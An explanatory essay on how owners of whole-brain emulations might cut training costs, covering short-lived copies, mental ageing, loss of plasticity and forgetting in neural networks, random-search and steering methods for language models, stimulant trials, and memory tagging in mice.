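People who work together for years learn one another's habits, and an owner who copied only one of them would lose most of the benefit, so Hanson expects owners to usually copy whole teams. The cost formula still applies if *c* is the team's running cost and *N* is the number of copies of the team. In trades that employ many workers, he expects team members to start together, retire or end together, almost never split up, and socialise mostly with each other. In niche trades, coworkers would be less likely to start or retire at the same time.

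He also expects team members to be similar in traits like age but to differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. A team could therefore include one copy who knows patents and another who knows tax. For many clients this would be as good as a single lawyer who knows both, and nobody would have to merge two minds.

### Short-lived copies

In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work. A copy starts at the beginning of the working day, does a task that often takes about a subjective hour, and ends or retires by the end of the day. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

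Much of the saving presumably comes from not running a worker while she rests. Hanson suggests that emulations might work 12 hours per subjective day. A permanent worker must then run for 24 hours to do 12 hours of work, while a copy who starts rested and stops at the end of her shift runs for only 12. If the permanent worker also has two days off a week, she runs for 168 hours to do 60 hours of work, or 2.8 hours for each hour of work. For a trade with thousands of workers, this saves far more than eliminating training altogether would.

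The disadvantage is that a short-lived copy cannot use what she learns from her task. If 1,000 copies each review one contract, the owner has 1,000 reviewed contracts and no lawyer with the experience of reviewing more than one of them. An owner could get around this by keeping one lawyer running permanently. She would do some of the work, keep up with changes in the law and learn from her mistakes, and the owner would save her each evening and start the next day's copies from that state. The cost is one continuous life, shared among all the copies. Anything the short-lived copies discover would still have to reach her in writing or conversation, since their memories can't be added to hers. (Owners might also use short-lived copies to limit what a worker can remember or plan.)

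### Where editing would still save money

The cost formula also limits what a local edit could be worth. If somebody could insert patent law into the generalist perfectly, instantly and at no cost, the owner would save only the cost of training, *cT*. This saving is 0.0025 per cent of the cost of running 10,000 retrained adults at work, but a fifth of the total cost when there is only one. Editing therefore saves the largest share of the cost in rare jobs, such as being the only expert in the patent law of a small country.

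Edits for rare jobs may not be worth developing one at a time. Each would save at most five subjective years of running one emulation, which is not much time for finding out where a brain stores its knowledge of patent law. But a general method that worked for many skills could save 500,000 subjective years of training if there were 100,000 rare jobs with one worker each. Whether editing is worthwhile therefore depends more on how many different skills the economy needs than on how many workers it has.

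Editing could also save calendar time when practice depends on a slow outside world. Five years of study take 1.8 days at 1,000 times human speed only if everything the student needs runs equally fast. Books, tutors and simulated clients can keep up, but patients who heal at the usual rate, crops and a patent office staffed by ordinary humans cannot. If six months of a five-year training are spent waiting for them, the training takes more than six months, however fast the student thinks. The owner can pause her while she waits, so the computing costs little more, but the delay might be expensive. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations might double roughly every month, in which case it would be 64 times as large after six months.

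Writing a skill into a brain requires a source for it, most likely another emulation who already has the skill. If such an emulation exists, the owner could hire a copy of her instead of editing. An edit is better only if the job requires both the new skill and something that a particular mind already has.

### Hanson's claim that minds grow inflexible

The calculations so far assume a working life *L* of 20 years, but Hanson thinks it could be much longer. He said on the podcast Future Thinkers that he chose 1,000 times human speed as typical partly because a worker would want to learn a job and then do it in roughly the same way for a subjective century or more. If she ran more slowly, the world would change too much before her career ended. After a century or two, he said, her mind would probably become fragile and find new things hard to learn, and younger workers would replace her. If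 *L* is 100 years, five years of training add only 5 per cent to the cost of a single worker, so editing would save less than the table suggests, even in rare jobs.

Hanson thinks this inflexibility is a property of adaptive systems in general. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he hypothesizes that a system adapted to one context tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this tendency in human and animal brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. If he is right, emulation would not cure mental ageing, because learning itself causes it.

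The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had argued against this in 2015, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*. He attributed much of the decline in old people's thinking to physical damage that software is unlikely to suffer, such as degraded connections, dying neurons, hormone shortages and inflammation. (An emulation would presumably inherit any damage the brain had when scanned, but the emulator need not add more.) Lemire also suggested that people who can already make a living with what they know have less to gain financially from learning something new.

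His main counterexample was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which Linus Torvalds wrote for one type of personal computer. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, ran much of the internet and had become the basis of Android phones. Lemire thought it was thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credited modularity, which lets a programmer trace a sound problem to a few thousand lines of code, and abstraction, which separates the program that plays a song from the one that operates the sound chip. He believed brains have both. If Hanson were right, it should be possible to measure a program's age by the damage its programmers have done. Heavily modified programs should also age fastest, but Lemire thought the opposite was true.

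About a year later, Hanson answered by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is the rest. The more content a system has, the harder it is to change its architecture. According to Overcoming Bias, Linux and Lemire's other examples lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change. Lemire had conceded that some companies were replacing the Oracle database because it wasn't designed to run on thousands of servers. Hanson took this as an example of an architecture that no longer fitted.

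The distinction makes Hanson's position easier to defend but weakens the conclusion about emulations. If patent law is content and the lawyer's general ways of reading and reasoning are architecture, she could keep learning new branches of law for centuries without difficulty. Hanson would have to show that learning a new trade requires a change in the brain's architecture. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias points out another gap. An architecture may lose flexibility because people have adapted it to particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough for the new task. Oracle seems to be an example of the second, so it is not good evidence that adapting an architecture makes it less flexible.

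In the same discussion, a reader defended Lemire's view of biological ageing by noting that muscle and liver cells also decline, although their tasks never change. The reader also claimed that artificial neural networks don't rot, because they can adapt in small steps and still work after each one, while rewriting a conventional program usually involves going through versions that don't work. The reply was that neural networks had not yet dealt with systems as complex as those in question.

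### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, came close to making the measurement Lemire had asked for. Loss of plasticity means a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Their networks had no cells that could age, so any decline had to come from the training.

In the main experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, for example cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The pairs came from 1,000 categories, which allow about half a million combinations. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. Because later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, a falling score would mean the network was learning less well. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 per cent right. By the 2,000th task, they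 did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can draw only the simplest distinctions. Dohare and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times for each setting and found the same decline with many network designs and training methods.

Another experiment separated this effect from forgetting by continuing to train the network on all the old categories as new ones were added. The network began with five categories and received five more at a time until it had 100. It was compared with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. At first its earlier learning helped, and it did better than the network trained from scratch. After 40 categories it began to lose plasticity, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

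A simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and reward did much worse. When the team changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, a standard learning method performed well until the first change and then steadily declined. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed at every attempt. Continued training on a single task can therefore ruin a network, at least when the network's own changing behaviour determines what it learns from.

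Inside the failing networks, Dohare and colleagues found that many units had become dormant or had come to do nearly the same thing as others. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training. For each unit it keeps a running score *u* of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights of its outgoing connections. The algorithm periodically takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit doesn't affect the network's behaviour until training changes those outgoing weights, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In the experiment with 100 categories, replacing roughly one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. In the picture-pair experiment,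 penalising large weights alone also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

These results support Hanson against the reader who said that networks don't rot, and against Lemire's suggestion that an artificial mind would have no reason to age. They do not support the idea that the decline is unavoidable. An owner could apply the remedy without understanding what each unit does, because it only requires measuring how much each one is used. Nobody has tried it on a brain model detailed enough to show whether it would work. It might not, because a rarely used neuron could hold something important, such as the memory of a wedding or the right response to a fire.

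People also learn for decades without anything like the robot's collapse, so brains preserve the ability to learn better than standard training methods do. A good emulation would copy whatever makes this possible, but nobody knows whether it would keep working for centuries, since no brain has run that long.

Dohare and colleagues found that the loss is often severe over many tasks but may not appear at all over a few. An owner who always trains from the saved generalist retrains each worker only once, however many trades there are. Short-lived copies avoid the problem even more completely. The 200,000 subjective years of work in the example of 10,000 copies could instead come from 73 million copies who each run for one day.

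An owner cannot keep using one saved generalist forever, because her knowledge of the world goes out of date. If the economy doubles every month, a generalist saved six months ago has missed six doublings, and each copy must catch up before she can learn a trade, which makes *T* longer. The owner could run the generalist from time to time to keep her up to date, but then she ages. Mental ageing would still matter for her, and for workers whose value lies in long experience.

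### Forgetting old skills

A lawyer who spends five years on patents might also lose some of what she knew about contracts. Artificial networks forget in this way so readily that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes the weights that hold the old skills, and if the training material contains nothing about contracts, nothing in the procedure protects what the network knew about them. Forgetting is different from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new tasks, and a network may have either problem without the other.

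How much a network forgets depends on how it learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two common ways to fine-tune a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested older abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

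Reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made them forget substantially more for the same gain on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and classify pictures of clothing. Its new task was to say whether a digit was even or odd. If the picture showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could do the task equally well in many ways. The team could then measure how much each way damaged its ability to classify clothing.

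The best predictor was how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the retrained one gives it *q*(*y*), the divergence is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

averaged over the questions in the new task. It is zero if the two networks answer identically. A curve based on this number accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small network, measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent.

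Suppose that the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise. If it practises by keeping only its own correct answers, it moves to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". If a supervisor instead labels every even digit "8", it learns to answer "8" every time. Both solutions are perfect, since any even digit counts as correct. The reverse divergence from the original network, KL(*q*‖*p*), is about 0.22 for the network that practised and 1.61 for the one that imitated. The team proved, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest reverse divergence. Reverse divergence predicted forgetting in the small network at 93 per cent, almost as well as the best measure, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

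Reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting beyond this. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network that had already learned by reinforcement did as well as reinforcement learning. Lai and others also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld's team tested that explanation on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, while one that used negative examples from another model forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training. These results favour the team's own explanation, though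 they still can't say why a larger shift on the new task damages unrelated skills, and they didn't test the largest models.

An emulated brain learns by different rules from these networks, so the results don't show how much the lawyer would forget. People change careers without losing their first language, which suggests that brains are much better protected against forgetting. If the results do carry over, the owner should let her work out her own answers to patent problems and correct them, instead of drilling her in somebody else's. The owner could also look for signs of forgetting by asking the saved lawyer and the retrained one the same patent questions and comparing how often they choose each answer. Testing the retrained lawyer on contracts would be more direct, but it would find damage only to the skills that somebody thinks to test.

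For most jobs the owner could tolerate a good deal of forgetting, because the contract lawyer is still saved and can go on doing contracts. Forgetting matters more when one lawyer must know both subjects, for instance to draft a contract that licenses a patent. She would have to keep practising contracts while she studied patents, so the training would take longer.

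## Adjusting a whole mind through global settings and trial and error

An owner could also leave the lawyer's knowledge alone and use global settings to change how her whole brain runs, which the black-box assumption allows.

### Drugs in software

An emulation would contain many numbers that apply to whole classes of cells. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, every neuron fires at the same voltage and every synapse has the same strength, so changing either number changes the whole brain. A human emulation would need many more such constants, and some would control processes that drugs act on. The stimulant methylphenidate, for example, slows the removal of dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between cells. An operator could imitate the drug by lowering one rate, unless the builders had left dopamine removal out of the emulation to save computing.

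A software drug would be more precise than a pill. It would start and stop when the operator chose, have no effect on the liver, and reach every copy at exactly the same dose. An operator could also restrict it to one region or one type of cell. Minnick's team did something similar by multiplying the output of one class of fly neuron by 0.15.

Fumarola and Ruan (2025), in *Knobs of the Mind*, gave an artificial network with fixed weights three settings loosely based on brain chemistry. They control how strongly the network pursues rewards, how much it explores, and how cautious it is around danger. The caution setting *k* subtracts *k* × e<sup>−*d*/3</sup> from the reward, where *d* is the distance to a threat. With reward at 2, exploration at −2 and caution at 0, the network was fast but reckless. With the settings at 1, 2 and 1, it became a curious explorer. Its weights, and so whatever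 it had learned, were the same in both cases.

### Trial and error on copies

Nobody would know in advance which settings help, so an experimenter would have to try them. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people could rerun such experiments from identical starting points. He was writing about values. Investors would want workers willing to work for very little, and might get them faster by trying software drugs, or even torture, on copies. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary. But an experimenter could use the same procedure to look for a lawyer who works faster. The 1,000 useful tweaks that Hanson assumes in his 2016 book would presumably come from such searches.

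Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how the search might go, as part of a wider argument about groups of copies that share their motives. His experimenter picks the best of thousands or millions of trainees, much as Hanson's owners do, and uses the winner as the template for the next generation. The experimenter could also alter the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. The procedure has five steps:

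1. Start from a saved state and change something, either a known setting or numbers picked at random.
2. Run many copies with the change and many without it.
3. Give them all the same work and score it.
4. If the altered copies do better, keep the change and save the result.
5. Repeat from the new saved state.

Trial and error doesn't require anyone to understand why a change works. But Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he thinks the method is feasible only if the experimenter can delete those copies and reuse their hardware. Anyone who regards the copies as people will see this as a great deal of harm. Shulman also expects that some improvements would depend on the quirks of one mind, while others would work on unrelated minds. He warns that firms in a very competitive economy might have to adopt changes that increase output even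 if they also raise the risk of insanity.

### How many copies a test needs

Suppose the lawyer's output varies by 10 per cent from one run to the next (one standard deviation), and a new setting would raise her average output by 1 per cent. One group of copies gets the setting and another does not. Each group needs

*n* = 2(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² (*σ*/*δ*)²

copies, where *σ* is the variation between runs and *δ* is the gain the experimenter wants to detect. If she accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.96. If she wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real gain, *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84. This gives about 1,570 copies in each group, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a gain of 0.1 per cent would take 100 times as many.

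If each copy works for one subjective day, the test uses 8.6 subjective years of running time. When 10,000 copies each work for 20 years, a 1 per cent gain is equivalent to 2,000 extra years of work. The search would therefore recover the running time it used if roughly one setting in 200 gave such a gain. In a trade with more copies, a lower success rate could be enough.

Chance would also produce false successes. Suppose the experimenter tries 1,000 settings, of which ten give the 1 per cent gain and the rest do nothing. She will find about eight of the ten, but about 25 of the useless settings will also look like improvements, so three quarters of her discoveries will be wrong. Retesting the 33 apparent improvements on new copies would eliminate nearly all the false ones with little extra testing.

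The experimenter can run much smaller tests by starting one altered and one unaltered copy from the same saved state and giving them the same contract. Part of the 10 per cent variation comes from things the two copies then share, such as how tired the lawyer is and how hard the contract is. She needs 1,570 × (1 − *ρ*) pairs, where *ρ* is the correlation between the outputs of the two copies in a pair, so a correlation of 0.9 means 157 pairs.

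If the emulator also repeats the same random events, a single pair shows exactly what the setting did to this lawyer on this contract that morning. The experimenter still needs to test other mornings and contracts, because a setting that helps a tired lawyer with a dull lease may hurt a rested one with a difficult merger. If the effect averages 1 per cent but varies between situations with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, she needs about 71 pairs.

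The advantage of identical starting states probably shrinks as the test gets longer. The altered copy notices something a moment earlier, follows a different train of thought, and after a few hours may be doing the work in a different order. The random events no longer fall on the same thoughts in both copies, so the correlation drops. Identical starting states should therefore help most with effects that appear quickly.

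### Slow side effects

Some of the worst effects may appear slowly. A setting that improves the lawyer's concentration in the first hour might ruin her sleep in the first month or her judgement in the third year. Hanson speculated in 1994 that even unmodified uploads might go crazy after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, in some way nobody yet knows. Running a copy faster shortens the calendar time, but she still has to live through the same number of subjective years before the harm appears.

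If the two groups of 1,570 copies each run for ten years, the test uses 31,400 subjective years instead of 8.6. At 1,000 times human speed, it takes less than four days. The main problem is therefore the cost of computing, which exceeds what a 1 per cent gain is worth to an owner of 10,000 workers. Detecting rare side effects also requires large groups. To be 95 per cent sure that a setting drives fewer than one copy in 1,000 insane, the experimenter must see about 3,000 copies finish the ten years without a case.

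An owner who uses short-lived copies can avoid most of this. The permanent lawyer stays on ordinary settings, and only the copies made from her each morning get altered settings. They end or retire before a slow side effect can appear, so a test of one working day is long enough. A retired copy would presumably go back to ordinary settings.

### Random search in language models

The five steps can also work on an artificial network, where the experimenter can change billions of weights at random instead of trying a few settings. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work on large networks, which most researchers had long thought hopeless because a random change can go wrong in so many directions.

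Evolution strategies need only the ability to copy a network, disturb it and score it, which is also what the owner of an opaque mind would have. In each round, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of a language model and added a different set of small random numbers to the weights of each. They scored all 30 on a task and then changed the original weights *w* by

*w* ← *w* + *α* × (1/30) Σ *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>*ε*<sub>*i*</sub>

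Here *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the random change made to copy *i*, *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> is how many standard deviations that copy scored above the average of the group, and *α* sets the step size. The method adds the changes from copies that scored above average and subtracts the changes from those that scored below, so it learns from all 30 copies. The models always gave their most probable answer, so any difference in score came from the weights and not from random word choice.

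The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The team compared the results with two standard reinforcement learning methods that had the same number of practice questions:

| Model | Correct before (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) | Evolution strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
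| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In another experiment, the team rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the team added a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained by evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. In one comparison of similarly successful models, the one trained by evolution strategies had moved less than a fifth as far from the original, measured by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of shift predicts forgetting, so evolution strategies may do less damage to other skills than one would expect from a blind search.

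These runs for short answers took 1,000 rounds, or 30,000 altered copies. If an emulated lawyer needed the same number and each copy worked for a day, the search would use 82 subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, it would finish in one calendar day if the 30 copies in each round ran at the same time. But there is no particular reason to expect the same number, since a human brain has far more adjustable connections than these models and a day of legal work is much harder to score than a sum. Qiu and colleagues also cannot say why 30 copies per round are enough, when earlier work used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. They suggest that only a few directions of change may matter for any one task, but nobody has checked whether that is true of a brain.

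*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that a single random change is often enough to improve a model. Gan and Isola measured what fraction of small random changes raised a model's score on a task by at least a given amount. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this fraction rose steadily with model size. For some tasks, most random changes helped.

This looks much better than Shulman's prediction that most alterations would impair the subject, but "helped" here means that the score went up on one task. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story-writing and chemistry. They found that a change that made a model better at one task often made it worse at others, and that this pattern was stronger in larger models. The changes were also very small, whereas Shulman was thinking of the equivalent of neurosurgery.

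To use these specialists, Gan and Isola test up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keep the 50 that score best on practice questions, and have those 50 vote on each answer. The copies can all be tested at the same time, so the search is very quick with enough processors. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 70 per cent on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. The method mostly matched or beat standard training, but it did considerably worse when it kept only the best model. An owner who copied the method would have to run 50 versions of the lawyer on every contract. Gan and Isola got around this by training one model on the group's answers. On school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's score from 58.8 per cent to 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for the vote.

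The method fails on untrained networks and on very small ones. To find out why, Gan and Isola trained a tiny network to continue curves. When it had been trained on many kinds of curve, random changes made it continue a line in many different ways, some of which fitted better than the unchanged network's answer. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it already did the task almost perfectly, and the changes did not improve it. Random changes to an untrained network barely altered its output. The method therefore seems to depend on what the network has already learned. An educated adult brain presumably contains plenty of such learning, although nobody knows whether it is close enough for random changes to reach.

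### What stimulants do to difficult thinking

People already change global settings in living brains when they take stimulants to work or study. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested three of these drugs on a task that resembles skilled work more closely than the usual tests of attention and memory do.

Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo, in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. The drug doses were high by clinical standards. Each time, they had two attempts at each of eight knapsack problems, in which the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The easiest problems can be solved by taking the items with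 the most value for their weight first. For harder ones, this rule works only after the solver has correctly chosen up to four other items.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. The value of the knapsacks they submitted fell by a small but statistically significant amount, although they tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had smaller effects on time and moves, which could have been due to chance.

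The quality of the effort got worse. Bowman and colleagues measured how much value each move added. This fell with all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 steps harder on the scale from zero to four. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that the drugs made their choices more random.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. This is a bad sign for the simplest kind of tweak, because Hanson's emulations would come from a small elite of very productive people. It was also hard to predict who would benefit. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine are supposed to act on the brain in similar ways, but people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other.

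A drug trial on 40 people gives an average over 40 different brains, so no one can say what the drug will do to the next person. A trial on 157 pairs of copies of one lawyer would avoid this problem, because the result would apply to every further copy of her. The experimenter would still have to choose the right test, and a quick test of attention would be a poor substitute for a day of real legal work. Bowman and colleagues also gave their participants standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control, and neither the scores nor the drugs' effects on them predicted how the drugs affected knapsack-solving.

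The study covers only single doses and one kind of puzzle, which required no learning. Stimulants may do more for learning. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve memory mainly when people are tested some time after learning, so the drugs may help the brain store what it has learned. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis that likewise found some effect of methylphenidate on memory, but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control. A setting that helped the lawyer remember her textbooks might make her a better lawyer, though it would save almost nothing on training in a common trade.

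Improving one aspect of learning may also worsen another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed weak electric currents through people's skulls while they learned about numbers. Stimulating one brain area made people learn faster but left what they had learned less automatic, and stimulating another did the reverse. An experimenter who measured only the speed of learning would have chosen the first area without noticing that it made the learning less automatic.

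### Persona vectors

A drug acts on any cell that has its target. Developers of language models can change a model's character more directly, still without knowing how the model works. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, patterns of internal activity associated with a trait such as flattery or a tendency to make things up.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. It starts from a plain description of the trait. Developers get the model to show the trait in some answers and not in others, and record its internal activity in both cases. A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages of that list:

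*v* = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Developers change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the vector while the model is running: *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the list at a chosen layer. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The weights don't change, so setting *α* to zero restores the original model. Developers can also monitor how far the activity already points along *v* to see whether the trait is emerging.

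The method should be easier to use on an emulation than on a living person. An experimenter could start many copies from one saved state, have half of them read a contract suspiciously and half read it trustingly, record the activity of every neuron, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Starting from the same state would remove much of the variation unrelated to suspicion. To make an emulation more suspicious, the experimenter could then give each neuron a small push in proportion to its difference. Nobody has done this with a brain, and it might not work, because thinking in a brain depends on when cells fire as well as how much. The emulation would also keep learning while the push was on, so months of it might leave the emulation permanently suspicious.

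Steering a language model by strengthening or suppressing a trait can damage the rest of its work, and the usual tests may not show the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that strengthening a trait makes a model's answers less coherent but hardly changes its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Suppressing a trait did less harm until the suppression became excessive. *FATE-5* (2026) compares ways of giving models different personalities in conversation. Steering produced the intended trait, but scored only 2.6 to 21.6 for naturalness on three models, compared with 39 to 45 for a gentler method.

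Steering sometimes lowers exam scores too. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a loss of about 3 points on MMLU with one method of steering towards honesty and 16 with another. The second method was meant to steer only when the model's activity looked dishonest, but it classed much ordinary text as dishonest. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports worse damage from a related method, which strengthens single internal features. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model to be "educational" cut its accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 per cent. Asking the model to behave that way did far less harm. An emulation's owner could likewise ask the lawyer to be more careful.

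Larger models seem to tolerate steering better. *Persona Matters* (2026) measures how much a change of persona alters the quality of short answers to school questions. The average shift was 0.172 of the full score in a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.021 in one with 32 billion. Answers about literature suffered more than answers about science. Steering can also do less damage if its strength varies with the situation. The system in *PERSONA* (2026) works this way, and it kept or slightly improved its MMLU score, largely because it applied almost no steering to exam questions.

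There may not be much room to strengthen good traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examines two models and finds that steering could bring out all ten undesirable traits tested. It hardly changed patience, gentleness and dependability, because both models already showed them. An owner who has chosen an unusually diligent lawyer may likewise find that a diligence setting does little, while many other settings could make the lawyer worse.

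### Whether a setting can supply a skill

None of these methods puts patent law into a mind that lacks it. A small number of settings can't hold enough information. If an owner has 1,000 settings with 1,000 positions each, choosing all of them takes about 10,000 bits, as much as 1,250 letters of text, and a patent lawyer knows much more than that. A persona vector contains more numbers, but they come from the mind's own activity. A vector extracted while the lawyer thinks about patents might make her think about them constantly, without teaching her anything new about them.

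The same limit applies to picking the best of many random changes. Choosing one network out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, far too few to contain a method for solving mathematics problems. If the chosen network solves problems that the original could not, nearly everything it needs must already have been in the original. Gan and Isola found that a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points on school mathematics from answers that had been right but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had previously got wrong. They also cite work by Morris and colleagues, who improved models' mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 numbers.

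Such an improvement can still be valuable. A lawyer who knows the law but loses her place in long contracts might become much more useful with a setting that keeps her attention from wandering. But Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes can take a model beyond what it could do before, and their gains level off as the models and the number of guesses grow.

A long search over individual connections doesn't have the same fixed limit, because every round adds a little more information. Evolution built brains this way. But all of that information has to come from the scores. To select copies who know patent law, the experimenter would need an exam that covers it and a very large number of copies guessing at the answers. Letting one copy read the law would take much less work.

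## Erasing and writing memories and skills in living brains

Neuroscientists have made something like local edits to single memories and skills in rats, mice and songbirds, although they cannot read a memory from a brain. They usually change the cells or synapses (the contacts between neurons) that the animal's own learning has marked.

### Tagging cells as they learn

The main tool is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Experimenters inject a harmless virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and infected neurons then make the protein. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes two such proteins. Channelrhodopsin-2 makes a neuron fire by letting positive charge in under blue light. Archaerhodopsin-3 silences a neuron by pumping positive charge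 out under green-yellow light.

To reach only the cells involved in one memory, experimenters use the fact that active neurons switch on certain genes, among them one called *c-fos*. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the usual method, which works like this:

1. The experimenters breed mice in which the switch for *c-fos* also produces a protein called tTA.
2. They inject a virus in which the gene for channelrhodopsin sits behind a second switch that only tTA can turn on.
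3. They feed the mice doxycycline, a drug that stops tTA from working, so no cell makes channelrhodopsin yet.
4. They take the drug away and put the mouse in a new situation. Cells that become active now make channelrhodopsin.
5. They give the drug again, so no further cells join the set. From then on, blue light activates the tagged cells.

The experimenters choose when to tag cells, and the mouse's brain determines which ones are tagged. According to Hoshiba and colleagues, Liu and others used the method in 2012 to tag cells in the hippocampus, a region needed for memories of events, while mice learned to fear a place. Shining light on those cells later made the mice freeze, which is how mice show fear. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram.

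Tagging also labels cells that were active during other events while the drug was absent. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, mice came off doxycycline 24 hours before training, so some of the tagged cells may relate more to the previous day than to the training.

### Removing a skill or a fear

In 2015 Hayashi-Takagi and others tagged single synapses instead of whole cells. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches. A spine grows when its synapse strengthens and shrinks when the synapse weakens. The team built a protein that collects in newly formed or recently enlarged spines and makes them shrink under blue light.

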